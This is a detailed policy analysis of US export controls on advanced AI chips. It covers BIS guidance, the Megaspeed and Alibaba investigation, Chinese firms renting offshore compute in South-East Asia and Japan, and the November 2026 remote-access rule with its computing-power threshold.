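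In the summer of 2025, the regulations required a license to sell the stronger chips to Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia only under a scheme that BIS had told its staff to ignore. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that the requirement for the weaker chips, those in the lower tier of 3A090, had stayed in section 744.23. On a literal reading, BIS was clearly still controlling sales of the weaker chips to these subsidiaries, while its position on the stronger ones was uncertain.

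On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department finished rescinding it. Baker McKenzie considered this a procedural irregularity that changed nothing for exporters in practice.

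Companies had asked BIS whether it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips when the Chinese-owned buyer was in a country such as Malaysia. On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS replied, "The answer is yes." *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls this a rare weekend release. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not cover it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

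BIS said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR could continue to use, store, service and dispose of chips bought in the meantime. Without that assurance, an operator might have broken a separate prohibition on dealing in goods it knows were exported unlawfully. Baker McKenzie note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. BIS also did not settle whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which could decide whether a joint venture with a Chinese partner needs a licence.

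A BIS spokesperson said that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023" (Tolomia, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026). Trump administration officials also disputed that there had been a gap (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Lawyers likewise called the document more of a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect its position because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

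Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) that BIS had to issue the guidance because it had stopped enforcing certain controls. He also said that BIS had left a related gap open, because chip factories such as TSMC's no longer had to make extra checks that the advanced chips they produced were not for Chinese shell companies.

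BIS has the stronger case on what the law required. Its diversion guidance of 13 May 2025 supports that case, although the May 2026 document does not mention it. In that guidance, issued the same day BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the agency told exporters to check whether a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China and to treat a refusal to answer as a red flag. A seller who had read that advice could hardly assume that the parent's location no longer mattered.

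McGuire has the stronger case on enforcement. GAO described the non-enforcement policy as a blanket one, and BIS took more than a year to tell the public that part of the scheme had survived. A letter to Nvidia did not inform the other companies that make or resell AI servers. The assurance to existing operators also suggests that BIS expected some of them to have chips sold without the necessary licence. The number of such chips is very uncertain. Tolomia repeats a figure in the hundreds of thousands, but it comes from a single unnamed supply-chain source who spoke to Reuters.

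None of this changed the position of independent providers. After 31 May 2026, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia clearly needed a licence to buy H100s, but it could still rent them from an independent provider there.

### Could BIS have used licence conditions?

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, including conditions on who may use the goods. Tan argues that BIS could always have used such conditions to restrict rentals from foreign data centres, but chose not to. If so, the gap was more a policy decision by successive administrations than a flaw in the law.

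The 2009 opinion supports him on the legal power. One question concerned a licence exception for computers that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines in person or over a network. BIS answered that this restriction continued to apply after a cloud provider received the computer, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR. The same was true of a licence with similar conditions. BIS exempted pooled systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That exemption would not have covered the owner of a dedicated cluster, who knows which servers each customer has.

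BIS has since used the power for AI chips, making screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of approval in its January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China. Tan's statement that BIS had not historically used its authority over remote access is therefore fair for rentals in third countries, but too broad for the chip controls as a whole.

BIS can set conditions on remote use only as part of a licence, and the Malaysian sale in June 2024 did not need one. BIS could have set such conditions in the Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries where chips did need licences. It had the least power in Southeast Asia, where the rentals were concentrated, because the independent providers in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand that rented chips to Chinese customers could import them without applying for a licence.

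BIS could have extended the licence requirement to those countries and then attached conditions. It tried something close to this with the AI Diffusion Rule, and since November 2026 exports to all four have needed licences again, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. But extending the requirement takes a new regulation that covers every other buyer in the country and places burdens on suppliers and allies that a condition on an existing licence does not. The House of Representatives has twice passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the legal definition of an export, and the Act's supporters evidently did not think the existing powers were enough.

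Tan suggests several reasons why BIS did not write a broader rule sooner. Rentals kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips and may have given US intelligence agencies some view of their work. Washington could also carry out the threat of a restriction only once, and China might respond with new limits on rare-earth exports. BIS already had trouble enforcing the controls on hardware. These are Tan's inferences, and he cites no BIS document that gives them as reasons. The lack of any licence is enough on its own to explain why a sale to an independent Malaysian provider carried no conditions.

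Extending the licence requirement to new countries would also not have covered chips already shipped. By 2026, data centres in South-East Asia held large numbers of chips that had arrived without a licence and so without conditions. To restrict their use, BIS had to regulate what happened after import, including a provider's decision to take on a new customer.

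## Documented cases and the scale of offshore use

No public register lists the Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad. Journalists have gathered most of the evidence from customs data, company filings, leaked business records and anonymous sources. That evidence is fairly good on who bought chips and which country they entered, but much weaker on who used them and for what.

The most detailed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out access to them. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export law. No court has ruled, and much of the business journalists have documented could have been lawful rental at the time.

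### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) reports that the company split off from a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region in November 2023. Alice Huang, its chief executive until 2025, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another company registered in Singapore.

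*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a later New York Times account of how the business worked. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, committed to being a customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and placed them in other companies' data centres, where Alibaba and its own customers could use them remotely. Two unnamed people described this arrangement. Five said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

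According to this account, YTL was the data-centre operator, Speedmatrix was the tenant, chip owner and compute provider, and Alibaba was the user. Malaysia's trade ministry has confirmed part of this on the record, describing Speedmatrix as a tenant that brings its own servers and AI chips into the country (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

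YTL Power, the group company that runs the site, denied helping to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and called reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" (Malaysiakini, *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, 2026). It said it offered colocation to several global customers, including large US cloud companies. A colocation provider could have hosted Speedmatrix's servers without dealing with Alibaba, so the denial and the five people's account do not necessarily conflict.

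Company filings show a financial connection too. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business.

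A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, and had taken the security in return. The person said such prepayments were common in the industry.

### What Megaspeed's internal records add

Reuters later reviewed internal documents covering 110 contracts, transactions and other agreements from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. Aivres, which supplied the servers in the table, is a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist.

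| Entry | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposits linked to Apex for 615 computing modules | March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
| Refundable deposits linked to Apex for 440 Blackwell systems | March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Apex agreement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity | Delivery due by 28 February 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| 249 GB300 Blackwell modules from Aivres | July 2025 | $804 million |
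| 3,450 H100 servers from Aivres, in two orders | Not given | $843 million |
| 3,066 H200 servers from Aivres, in two orders | Not given | About $746 million |
| 96 megawatts from YTL DC South for seven years | May 2025 | $897 million |

Some of these entries appear to describe two sides of the same deal. A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 chips and performs 180 petaflops, or 180 quadrillion operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. A set of 249 racks would hold 17,928 chips and perform 44,820 petaflops, exactly the capacity in the Apex agreement. Speedmatrix therefore seems to have ordered 17,928 Blackwell chips to serve one Alibaba contract. Similarly, one of the H200 orders was for 2,248 servers, and a separate $445 million agreement with Apex covered 2,248 computing modules.

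The deposits were also close to the price of the machines, at about $3.45 million per module. In Speedmatrix's order, each GB300 module cost about $3.2 million, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the modules were similar, Alibaba's subsidiary put up roughly the full cost of the hardware it was going to rent. The two March entries amend the same agreement and may overlap, so adding them together could double-count.

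The licence requirement depended on the buyer's parent company. Alibaba's large deposit did not make it Speedmatrix's parent, although a customer that pays for machines in advance and holds security over them bears much of an owner's financial risk.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month before the GB300 order, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). If Aivres delivered the order, the chips went to a group that Nvidia had stopped supplying. Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the deals may have needed.

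### Imports and suspected diversion

News reports give very different figures for Megaspeed's business. The New York Times used records from the trade-data company ImportGenius and found that the Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion, or around 136,000 chips. Its count drew on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data from 2023 to November 2025, and more than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series, Thairath Online reports. The $13.3 billion in the internal records includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is a poor measure of how much hardware Megaspeed bought.

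Bloomberg also found that imports exceeded the hardware in use, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Comparing the chips' power needs with Megaspeed's data center capacity gives a rough check. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a low figure for Blackwell, 136,000 chips would need about 190 megawatts. The YTL lease covered half of that. A proposed deal for another 100 megawatts had delivery dates in 2026, after the customs count ended. Megaspeed also had smaller leases in Malaysia and sites in Indonesia and Thailand, so it may have had enough capacity to run all the chips. Some could equally have been in storage, waiting for a data hall to open. The gap between imports and use is a good reason for inspectors to count the servers, but it does not show that any were sent to China.

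Only two of the New York Times' unnamed sources directly alleged smuggling, saying that chips meant for data centres like the one in Johor were sometimes smuggled into China. BIS inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024, and the findings added to its inspectors' suspicions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)). Their presence in Shanghai is much harder to explain than it would be in Johor, because Chinese firms can rent chips without bringing them into China. The link to Huang is not evidence that these chips came through Megaspeed. Only serial numbers or shipping documents could show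 whether they did.

Another possibility is that Megaspeed or one of its subsidiaries bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company. The New York Times noted that remote service to customers in China was "not necessarily illegal" but could be unlawful if the chips were bought that way. Nvidia denied in October 2025 that Megaspeed had ties to China, although according to the US government, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier.

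### The investigations and the Entity List

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

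The two departments published this chronology on 17 November 2026, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Eight days earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, had summarised a New York Times account in which the Commerce inquiry stalled. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) dates the lawyer's contact with investigators to August 2025 and cautions that the story relies mainly on anonymous government sources. The Commerce Department maintains that it followed the rules. In both versions, the case moved to the Justice Department. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public.

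Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The inquiry covers the company and six people linked to it. Making a false declaration is a different offence from breaking US export rules, and it could be easier to prove because prosecutors would not have to show who used the chips. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests.

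On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List:

- Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore;
- Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and
- Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand.

The listing covers everything subject to the EAR, including many spare parts and much of the software for existing servers, as well as new chips. BIS will review licence applications under a presumption of denial.

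BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that a diversion occurred, or identify any chips that reached unauthorised users. An interagency committee can make such a listing without prior notice, on evidence well short of what a conviction would require. The listing shows that the US government took the suspicion seriously, but adds no public evidence for it.

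Alibaba called the inclusion of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. Megaspeed has said it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang left in August 2025. It also hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports, whose claims it considers unsupported by verifiable evidence.

Data-centre operators had begun to act before the listing. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site and gave the space to the cloud provider Zenlayer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Tan Ai Leng reported that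 Malaysia's government had prepared a warning to operators. Removing a tenant protects the operator, but the tenant may take its servers with it, and the authorities then have to find them again.

The Information reported that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022. The report does not show that Nvidia relaxed its checks.

### INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance

Three other arrangements involve better-known methods of renting and no public accusation of smuggling.

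INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia fill 32 racks of 72 chips each. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold the racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million, and that INF Tech would use them. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export rules. Indosat was an established company with no Chinese parent, so it could buy the chips without a licence and rent them out. The case is useful mainly as an ordinary example in which every company in the chain could point to a rule that allowed its part.

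Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging group, gained access to Blackwell chips in Japan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company, had about 15,000 of them at a site near Osaka and that Tencent was the main customer, through an intermediary. Unnamed people identified Tencent to the newspaper. Limits on exports to South-East Asia would not have applied to this arrangement, and even the AI Diffusion Rule would have done little to stop the chips from entering Japan.

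ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned a much larger deployment in Malaysia. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, on about 36,000 Blackwell chips for AI research and development. Aolani was to buy the chips from Aivres. Aolani's spokesperson said the company was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4 per cent of the planned $2.5 billion. Despite the article's headline, most of the cluster was therefore still only planned in March 2026.

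In Thailand the public evidence for ByteDance is of electrical capacity booked from DayOne, which gives no number of AI chips.

| User | Hardware and place | Evidence on the user | Legal status before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia chips run by Speedmatrix in Johor; number unknown | Five unnamed people, company filings, internal records | Disputed; lawful if a genuine rental from a company with no Chinese parent |
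| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Press reports; INF Tech replied to them | Rental, apparently lawful |
| Tencent | Much of a site with about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka | Unnamed people | Rental, apparently lawful |
| ByteDance | About 36,000 Blackwell chips planned in Malaysia | Unnamed people; Aolani confirmed a much smaller operation | Rental, apparently lawful if Aolani has no Chinese parent |

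Aivres appears in three of the four cases. As a US company, it could lawfully buy Nvidia products and resell them if it followed the export rules, even though its Chinese affiliate was on the blacklist. With that many sales of this kind, Aivres would have been an obvious supplier for BIS to ask about end users.

### Estimates of the total

No one has published a count of the advanced chips that Chinese companies use offshore. The available estimates measure other things, so each can be far too high or too low as a count of those chips.

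The broadest account is a New York Times analysis of investment filings, trade records and industry data, reported in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). The Times found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, or about a third. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies in the region with such ties by the end of September 2026.

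A third of the data centres may hold more or less than a third of the computing power, because the count gives small and very large sites equal weight. A building with one Chinese customer may also serve mostly Americans. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology groups both spending billions on Malaysian data centres. The analysis could also understate Chinese use, since it could miss a Chinese customer that came through a reseller and it leaves out Japan, where Tencent rented.

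ByteDance has installed far fewer chips than its booked power could support, as far as the public evidence shows. Its 838 megawatts with DayOne could run about 600,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each if the power were used for nothing else. But some of the halls are unfinished, some of the capacity is in Finland, and not all of it is for AI servers.

Customs data come closest to counting actual chips, but they don't show who uses the chips after import. Bloomberg attributed imports of 136,000 chips over nearly three years to one company, Megaspeed, and Alibaba may have used most of them or only a fraction. Customs records can also miss chips that enter under a general description, or count chips more than once when they move between Malaysia and Indonesia.

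| Measure | Figure | Stage it captures | Main reason it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with Chinese owners or customers | At least 29 of 85 | Construction | Ignores size and the share that Chinese firms use |
| ByteDance's capacity with DayOne | 838 megawatts | Booking | Includes ordinary servers and unfinished halls |
| Megaspeed's imports | About 136,000 chips | Arrival in the country | Does not identify the user |
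| The Aolani cluster | About 36,000 chips | Planning | Most were not yet running |

The evidence indicates that companies with large Chinese customers brought well over 100,000 advanced chips into South-East Asia in about three years. Undisclosed rentals would add to that, perhaps a great deal. Adding up the chips in the named cases gives a higher total of about 190,000, most of it from Megaspeed's imports, but this mixes planned chips with imported ones and counts everything Megaspeed bought as used by Chinese customers.

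### Training advanced models

Some of these clusters were large enough to train an advanced model, if the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations serves as the yardstick. In the 72-chip racks, each Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Assuming that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the time needed to reach 10^26 operations is:

time = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4)

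ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would take about 32 days to perform 10^26 operations. The 17,928 chips that Speedmatrix ordered would take about 65 days if they were all in one place. INF Tech's cluster would take about 500 days, which fits the view that it could adapt a leading model but not train a new one. The largest developers have probably exceeded 10^26 operations since BIS chose that figure in January 2025, so training a current leading model would take longer.

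These calculations show what the hardware could do, but the public evidence that Chinese companies used it this way is weaker. The Financial Times, citing people with direct knowledge, reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the Aolani cluster was for research and development, which could include training, experiments and testing. The records for Speedmatrix give capacity and prices but do not identify any model.

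Some leading Chinese models were quite likely trained partly abroad. The companies had the need, the money and access to suitable clusters, and several unnamed sources describe such training. Nobody has published evidence of how much offshore chips contributed, such as job logs or a developer's account of where a named model was trained. A company may also have used the same cluster to train a model one month and run an online service the next.

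### Military use

Claims of military use depend largely on institutional connections. The New York Times reported that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a Hangzhou research laboratory that has strong ties to China's military and whose researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Three people familiar with the relationship described it to the newspaper. The lab's director, Wang Jian, built Alibaba's cloud business and was the company's chief technology officer.

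The connection is serious, but the newspaper said it was unclear whether Alibaba had passed any of Megaspeed's chips to the lab. Alibaba denies doing military work and called the report "groundless". Its part in founding the lab does not show that the lab had access to a cluster in Johor, since a group as large as Alibaba has many uses for computing power.

Other facts in the Megaspeed case are not evidence of military use, though they can look like it. Washington had already sanctioned Inspur for supplying technology to the Chinese military, but Inspur was connected to the seller of the servers. US officials describe Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the US officials are right, that would not show what Alibaba's engineers ran on the chips. The November 2026 listing is based on the risk of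 diversion, not on an allegation of a particular military project.

No public evidence ties INF Tech's, Tencent's or ByteDance's offshore chips to a military workload, but this is weak reassurance because such evidence would be hard to find. Providers generally did not monitor their customers' work, so the clearest traces of a military project on a rented cluster would have been in the customer's own files, which US investigators in Singapore or Johor could not easily have seen.

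## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

The main requirement of the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends on where a customer's group has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer can use. BIS does not need proof that a workload is military. Such proof is so hard to get that a control requiring it would seldom apply.

The rule has two main parts. A new section 744.24 of the EAR controls chips for data centres that serve restricted customers, and an amendment to section 742.6 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, four of them in South-East Asia. The rule also gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the top tier of 3A090 if the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in certain countries.

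### What section 744.24 requires

Under the section, anyone who exports or reexports an advanced chip or server, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives restricted companies a significant volume of computing power. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers items in 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory, as well as the related ".z" products and the associated software and technology.

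The preamble covers foreign data centres "wherever located", provided the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. The list has more than 20 countries, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, although the documented cases all involve Chinese companies.

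This test applies to companies rather than individuals, so a Chinese engineer who works for a French company does not trigger it, but the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group does. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote the control to cover "direct or indirect" access "to or for" a restricted company, so going through a reseller does not remove the requirement. In the invented Johor example, the user's 2,000 H100s, with nearly 32 million TPP, would easily fall under the rule even though three companies stand between the user and the building's operator.

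Those companies are still liable only if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that the user belongs to a restricted group. BIS considers what they knew at the time of the transaction, so a manufacturer that made proper enquiries before a sale does not become liable just because the buyer finds a Chinese customer a year later. BIS does expect "robust due diligence" from chip exporters, foundries and data centres, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries.

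The rule's biggest departure from earlier practice is that it covers chips already exported. For example, the Malaysian provider that bought 2,000 H100s in June 2024 rented them all to a Shanghai company a year later. If that rental began today, the provider would need a licence before serving the customer, even though the servers would not move or change owner. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original export.

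BIS is less clear about who should apply. The preamble names "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". In the Johor hall, the chip owner, the compute provider and the building operator are three different companies. The compute provider is probably the natural applicant, because it has the contracts for computing time and can end the service. The chip owner has the most to lose if nobody applies, because it will want to buy more chips. Companies will presumably settle who applies in their contracts, though these do not bind BIS.

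Section 744.24 also has no *de minimis* exception, which usually exempts foreign-built machines with a small enough share of controlled US parts. Suppliers cannot rely on that exception when they know about a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain. It would rarely have helped with AI servers, because chips make up much of their price. It might have mattered more for chips inside a larger system, where cooling, networking and storage reduce the chips' share of the total value.

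Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside the section. The preamble's words "wherever located" would include them, but the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Virginia is none of these. In June, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) warned that American cloud infrastructure could be supplying the computing power that Chinese developers lack, and that providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. An export control does little to change this for servers in the United States.

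### How many chips exceed the threshold

An H100's TPP is about 15,830. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758.05

The limit allows up to 758 H100s, though rounding in the chip's published speed could change that number by one. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that an ordinary buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule.

It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for the chips whose sale to China it would consider case by case, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. About 572 chips just under that ceiling would exceed the threshold. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks performs about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. Three hundred of these chips add up to exactly the threshold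 of 12 million, so four full racks stay below it and five exceed it.

The later GB300 version of Blackwell is much faster on 4-bit numbers, at about 15 quadrillion operations per second by Nvidia's figures. Because TPP is the highest result across all bit lengths, the GB300's TPP is about 60,000, and a third rack would exceed the threshold. BIS set the threshold in TPP rather than number of chips, so as chips get faster, it will apply to smaller clusters unless BIS raises it.

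All the large deployments described in the press exceed it many times over, even at 40,000 TPP per chip:

| Deployment | Blackwell chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia | About 2,300 | 92 million | 8 |
| Datasection's site near Osaka, with Tencent as main customer | About 15,000 | 600 million | 50 |
| Speedmatrix's July 2025 order | 17,928 | 717 million | 60 |
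| Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance | About 36,000 | 1.44 billion | 120 |

Aolani said it was operating only about 4 per cent of the planned hardware by value. If that means about 1,400 Blackwell chips, and ByteDance can use all of them, this first stage is nearly five times the threshold.

A cluster just below the limit is still useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it came out in December 2024. It used H800 chips, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed for AI work but slower connections between chips. On 758 of them, the same training would take:

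2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours

That is about five months, compared with less than two for DeepSeek, which had 2,048 chips. A commercial laboratory would find five months slow but could probably tolerate it.

Training one of today's largest models this way is not feasible. A cluster with 12 million TPP can theoretically perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure BIS used in January 2025 to identify the most powerful models. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time to a little over five years, which is still too long to be practical.

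BIS says it aims to prevent restricted companies from "training or running" advanced models at this level of computing power. The threshold works better against training than against running. Several hundred H100s are enough to adapt an existing model or serve a large number of users, and a company can repeat this across many data centres because each copy of a finished model works independently. Training a single model across distant sites is much harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

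TPP also doesn't measure how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week is over the threshold with about 134,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for three years stays under it with more than 18 million. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal started from the chip-hours in providers' bills, which measure how much work a customer can do. But a provider can apply BIS's measure before the service starts, using only the contract.

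### One customer or all of them together

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same Malaysian data centre. Each company's chips total about 4.7 million TPP, and all three companies' chips total about 14.2 million. The provider needs a licence if BIS adds the three totals together, but not if it counts them separately.

Lawyers describe the threshold differently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to more than 12 million TPP supplied "to an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country. Morrison Foerster refer to access at a data centre by restricted "companies". They also suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from what they sell to others. That advice makes more sense if the threshold applies to restricted customers'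 combined access.

The preamble doesn't settle whether a provider's restricted customers are counted separately or together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" when it introduces the control, but to "companies" when it discusses later changes of use. Counting customers separately would fit the control's purpose better, because three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot pool them to train a model. Counting them together fits the form of the control, which applies to chips going into a data centre rather than to individual contracts. A cautious provider will add its restricted customers together until BIS says otherwise.

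Whichever reading is correct, the count covers "linked data centres" as well as single sites. Morrison Foerster describe these as sites whose networks let them pool resources, share work and copy data between them, so that they operate as one system. A digital connection can be enough to link them. If linked sites were counted separately, a provider could stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's servers over several buildings on the same campus.

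It is unclear how far the definition reaches. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centres so that one can take over when another fails. On a broad reading, a provider with sites in Johor, Tokyo and Frankfurt would have to add up its restricted customers in all three, although nobody could train a model efficiently across them. On a narrow reading, two halls that a customer can use together might count separately because the provider manages them as different systems. The definition also does not clearly cover the data centres of unconnected providers, which normally cannot learn how much a customer rents elsewhere.

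It is also unclear how to count chips in shared cloud systems, because TPP measures capacity, not use. If a customer normally uses 100 chips from a pool of 5,000, BIS could count those 100, the largest number the customer's contract allows or, least plausibly, the whole pool. Dedicated clusters avoid this problem because the contract fixes the number of chips. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key subjects for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

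### Recommender systems and licence review

The licence requirement in section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show.

The exemption could benefit ByteDance greatly, because its business depends on recommending videos. According to Yang's summary of DayOne's prospectus, the capacity ByteDance booked from DayOne was for video and e-commerce. If that is right, much of that capacity either contains no restricted chips or may qualify for the exemption.

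The exemption is hard to apply because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and a provider renting out bare-metal servers normally cannot see which they are doing. A mixed cluster also raises the question of whether exempt chips count toward the threshold. Suppose a Chinese customer uses 1,000 H100s for a recommender and 500 for experiments with language models. The 500 chips have about 7.9 million TPP, so the customer is below the threshold if the exempt chips do not count and far above it if they do.

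The exemption applies to remote use. BIS's May guidance restated a separate licence requirement for sales to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and it includes no comparable exception. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could therefore need no licence to rent chips for recommending videos but still need one to buy them.

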